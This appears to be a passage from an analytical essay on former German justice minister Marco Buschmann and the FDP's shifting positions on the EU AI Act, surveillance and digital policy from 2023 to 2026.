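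The reform also lets the Federal Police use AI to spot movements that suggest a crime, such as someone drawing a knife, or an emergency, such as a helpless person falling onto the tracks. This software need not identify anyone, which makes it less intrusive than face recognition, but it has to analyse everyone in view, without any suspicion against them. Buschmann's objection to data retention would apply here too, though with less force if the system stores nothing about people who are just waiting for a train.

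The FDP had no seats in the Bundestag that passed the reform, and Buschmann's view of it is not known. The coalition's intention not to use the AI Act's exceptions had ended when the coalition broke up.

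## How did his position fit the FDP's digital policy?

Buschmann agreed with his party about surveillance but was happier with the AI Act than other leading FDP politicians were. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, opposed the final text until three days before the vote. A year later Christian Dürr, who led the party in the Bundestag, wanted the Act rebuilt. Buschmann is not known to have publicly contradicted either of them.

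### The parliamentary group's AI paper

In November 2023, as the trilogue neared its end, the FDP's group in the Bundestag published a paper on making full use of the opportunities of AI (FDP-Fraktion, 2023). It contains proposals for ten fields, including transport, health, schools, farming and defence. Nearly all of them are about using AI, often in public services, and the paper does not mention the AI Act.

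The boldest proposal concerns family benefits. Software would help parents apply, identify the responsible authority and check the claim, and an official would approve the result. Once the system made almost no mistakes, it would decide without the official. A parent who disagreed could object and have a person review the decision.

The group's plan goes well beyond anything Buschmann is known to have proposed. Under the AI Act, software that helps an authority decide who receives essential benefits is generally high-risk and needs human oversight. The plan would eventually bring in a human only after an objection. This would help only parents who know they are entitled to the money, because those who assume the computer was right won't object. EU data protection law allows fully automated decisions if a statute authorises them and provides safeguards, so the plan may have been lawful. But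 the group did not explain how it would fit with the AI Act, which an FDP minister was helping to negotiate.

The group also wanted AI to look for tax and benefit fraud, which it estimated cost 113 billion euros a year. Its reasoning partly matched Buschmann's. It wrote that AI fails in much of law enforcement because the data do not exist or because collecting them would intrude massively on people's freedom, whereas tax offices already have plenty of data. It still wanted a law to ensure control of the algorithms.

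But Buschmann also wanted a concrete suspicion to come first, and software that searches every tax return for anomalies examines everyone to find suspects. The group could have answered that tax offices have always checked the returns of people they do not suspect.

The paper is closest to Buschmann on the courts. He had defended language AI for the judiciary that summer, and the group now wanted to expand pilot projects gradually, with scientific evaluation. It envisaged AI assistants that would help judges draft judgments, find reasons for them and anonymise documents. It hoped they would clear the backlog of mass claims and might even make judgments more objective. That last hope is hard to reconcile with the paper's final chapter, where the group wrote that AI can never be neutral because it learns from data people have produced.

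The group wrote little about regulation. It wanted experimental clauses that would let schools test AI tools, workable rules for AI in health care with strong protection for patients' data, and a regulatory framework that promotes innovation in farming technology. The only ban it wanted was a worldwide one on lethal autonomous weapons, which act without human influence.

The FDP group also wanted Germany to agree on principles for AI with its EU, transatlantic and G7 partners rather than act alone. Three months later Buschmann praised Europe as a pioneer. The two positions are compatible if the group was warning only against separate national rules.

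### Wissing's two commitments

Wissing spoke about AI more often and more concretely than Buschmann. In an April 2023 interview with *Bild am Sonntag*, which the FDP republished as *WISSING-Interview* (2023), he called for a European legal framework before it was too late. He said the law should permit AI only if it respected European values such as democracy, transparency and neutrality. Taken literally, this is stricter than the AI Act, which places no duties on most systems. But he also warned that excessive regulation would leave AI to totalitarian states that want to use it to restrict freedom.

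Wissing's interviewers raised a case in which these two commitments conflicted. Italy had recently barred ChatGPT from using Italians' data. Wissing called a ban "completely the wrong way". If every European country followed Italy, he said, nobody would develop AI applications in Europe, and people who still wanted the technology would depend on American and Chinese systems.

This is a good argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against a temporary order to correct a company's practices. Italy let ChatGPT return about two weeks after the interview, once OpenAI had made changes. Still, Wissing had said whether he leaned towards innovation or protection when the two conflicted, and there is no comparable answer from Buschmann.

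### The dispute over foundation models

In autumn 2023 the trilogue came close to failing over foundation models. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for their developers. In November, Germany, France and Italy proposed in a joint paper that developers instead regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Every developer would have had to take part and publish "model cards" describing its models, but would have faced no sanctions at first.

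The three governments argued that the law should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. They reasoned that the danger comes from how a model is used, so rules for the model itself would also burden its harmless uses. They also had an industrial interest, because binding rules could have slowed down Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, young companies trying to compete with OpenAI.

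The main objection to exempting the model is that its developer knows things about it that customers cannot find out. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model usually cannot inspect the training data or correct a bias at its source. If the law covers only the finished tool, the small firm must answer for flaws it did not cause and may be unable to fix. The exemption can therefore protect one innovative company and disadvantage many others.

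Germany's position had hardened since August, when the government had said only that foundation models should not count as high-risk in themselves. Wissing welcomed the agreement with France and Italy. Buschmann's ministry shared the lead in the negotiations, so his officials probably contributed to the German position, but he is not known to have commented on the joint paper.

The December compromise made the duties binding, so the three governments lost the argument about principle. Buschmann accepted this within weeks, but Wissing did not.

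### The dispute of January 2024

Wissing's opposition mattered because Germany normally abstains in the Council when its coalition's ministries cannot agree, and under the Council's majority rules an abstention has the same effect as a no. Germany could not have stopped the Act alone, since a blocking minority normally needs at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. But Germany, France and Italy together have almost half of that population, so if all three had withheld their votes, they would have needed only one more country to block the Act.

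On 26 January the KI Bundesverband (2024), an association of around 450 AI companies, warned against letting the Act fail. It criticised the Act's definition of AI and said lawmakers would quickly have to clarify and adapt the text if it passed, but it thought failure might do more damage. European elections were approaching and a new Commission would have to form afterwards, so failure could have left companies uncertain for months about introducing AI products. The association asked whether a political signal justified that uncertainty. Its members were the kind of companies Wissing wanted to protect, so its warning weakened the economic case for Germany to reject the Act.

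The association also complained that surveillance of public spaces was primarily a matter of security policy, which the responsible bodies should settle separately. This suggests that biometric surveillance, which Svenja Hahn had objected to, had become part of the argument about Germany's vote. Surveillance was Buschmann's own subject, so his silence on it is more surprising than his silence on foundation models.

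Wissing gave way on Tuesday, 30 January. Table.Media reported that the economics and justice ministries had announced Germany would vote yes that Friday. According to Verdict, Wissing said he had pushed for more innovation-friendly rules and secured improvements that would spare small and medium-sized companies disproportionate requirements. He did not publish the details of the settlement. Negotiators had reached a political agreement on the Act in December, so it is hard to tell whether he changed anything in it or won promises about how Germany would apply it.

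Buschmann's own role is unclear. He may have persuaded Wissing to agree, or left that to Habeck or the chancellor. But his ministry could hardly have announced the approval against his will, and he publicly praised the Act on the day of the vote. He therefore supported approval while a fellow FDP minister was still resisting it or had only just stopped.

Wissing was still unenthusiastic after the Act entered into force. He said in the interview published by Aussiedlerbote that he would have liked a more innovation-friendly law but that "a compromise is better than no regulation at all". This is a lower standard than Buschmann's "right balance".

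He was mainly worried about legal uncertainty. He said that start-ups wanted to develop technology, not employ mostly lawyers, and that developers would avoid Europe if they could never be sure they were complying with the law. He wanted lean supervision by authorities that companies already knew. Buschmann could have agreed with all of this, since it concerns how Germany applies the Act and doesn't change the text.

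### Dürr's demand and the 2025 election programme

When the coalition broke up in November 2024, Buschmann resigned with most of the FDP's ministers. Wissing left the party but stayed in the cabinet and took over the justice ministry in addition to his own, so he was running Buschmann's old ministry when the AI Act's first prohibitions took effect in February 2025.

Buschmann moved to the FDP's headquarters and by December was presenting the election programme, whose core themes the party listed as education, economic growth with lower burdens, and a state that works. He was still general secretary-designate on 9 January 2025, and by mid-May he was giving up the post. He either held the office or was about to take it when Dürr attacked the AI Act on 10 February, two weeks before the federal election.

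Dürr said the Act had to go back to the "assembly hall", according to the FDP's *Deutschland droht den Anschluss zu verlieren* (2025). He wanted the law to exempt base models in principle and cover only finished products, and he wanted research and development to be free of regulatory requirements. The Act already exempts research and development, except for tests under real-world conditions, so the second demand would have changed less than it seemed to. Exempting base models would have removed a central part of the December 2023 compromise and gone even further than the joint paper, which provided for mandatory codes.

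Dürr also thought Europe had acted too early. He said business models should come first and regulation afterwards, or Europe would stifle the technology's potential. Wissing had argued nearly the opposite in 2023, when he wanted rules before it was too late. The Act's history gives Dürr some support, because its drafters had not foreseen ChatGPT and lawmakers had to add rules for such models halfway through. But waiting also has a drawback, because a practice such as social scoring is easier to ban before authorities and companies depend on it.

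The FDP's programme, *Alles lässt sich ändern*, was milder than Buschmann's position. The party promised to make the AI Act "significantly more innovation-friendly" in its implementation. It did not call for the law's repeal, although in the same programme it demanded the complete abolition of several EU laws on sustainability reporting and supply chains. The FDP considered training data the most important condition for making Germany a leading location for AI.

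As far as is known, Buschmann never publicly took up Dürr's demand, but he did attack Brussels in general terms. In Kords and Grupe's *BUSCHMANN-Interview* (2025), published in the *Schwäbische Zeitung* on 9 January, he said the EU had become the main source of bureaucracy and had issued some 13,000 new legal acts between 2019 and 2024, far more than twice as many as the United States. He did not mention the AI Act, which was one of them. The number is a poor measure of burden, because a minor technical decision counts as much as a law that regulates a whole technology.

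On civil liberties, the programme is much like Buschmann's speeches. The party rejected data retention and chat monitoring and proposed his quick freeze instead. It also rejected automated face recognition in public spaces, with no exception for emergencies, which is stricter than the AI Act and probably stricter than his proportionality test would require. It wanted a permanent independent commission to weigh freedom against security whenever parliament considers new surveillance powers.

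The FDP wanted to provide past judgments as training data and to explore AI thoroughly in the courts, as long as it did not replace judges' decisions. Buschmann had not mentioned this limit when he defended language AI for the judiciary in 2023.

### After the election

The FDP won 4.3% of the vote on 23 February 2025, below the 5% threshold, and lost all its seats, including Buschmann's.

He stepped down as general secretary at the party congress on 16 May. In his farewell speech, reported in the FDP's *Zeit für ein neues Kapitel* (2025), he said a liberal party stood "either for the whole of freedom or for nothing at all". He meant freedom in the economy, society and private life, and he included data protection. He also warned that anyone who tried to lead the FDP to the right would ruin it.

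The speech defended the party's breadth at a moment when it might have been tempted to become purely a party of business. Applied to AI, it would mean that the FDP had to address surveillance as well as campaign against burdens on software companies. It is less useful where one person's freedom limits another's, as when a company wants to keep its hiring software secret and a rejected applicant wants to know how it judged her. As Buschmann left, the congress elected Dürr, the FDP's sharpest critic of the AI Act, as party leader.

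Buschmann then returned to legal practice, joining White & Case in Berlin as counsel for mergers and acquisitions in February 2026, according to Leaders League's *Dr. Marco Buschmann, former Federal Minister of Justice in Germany* (2026). That spring he also joined the advisory board of Acceederate, a regulatory-technology firm. Such firms sell software that helps companies comply with regulation, so the post is close to the practical questions the AI Act raises. But it doesn't show what he thinks of the Act, and he has made no known statement on AI since leaving office.

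The FDP was still using Buschmann's old maxim, "when in doubt, for liberty", after he left the party leadership. It appears in *Neustart Deutschland* (2026), a party resolution of July 2026 that called for a change of mentality from mistrust to trust and a general overhaul of regulation. In January 2025, Buschmann had likewise described bureaucracy as an expression of the state's mistrust of its citizens.
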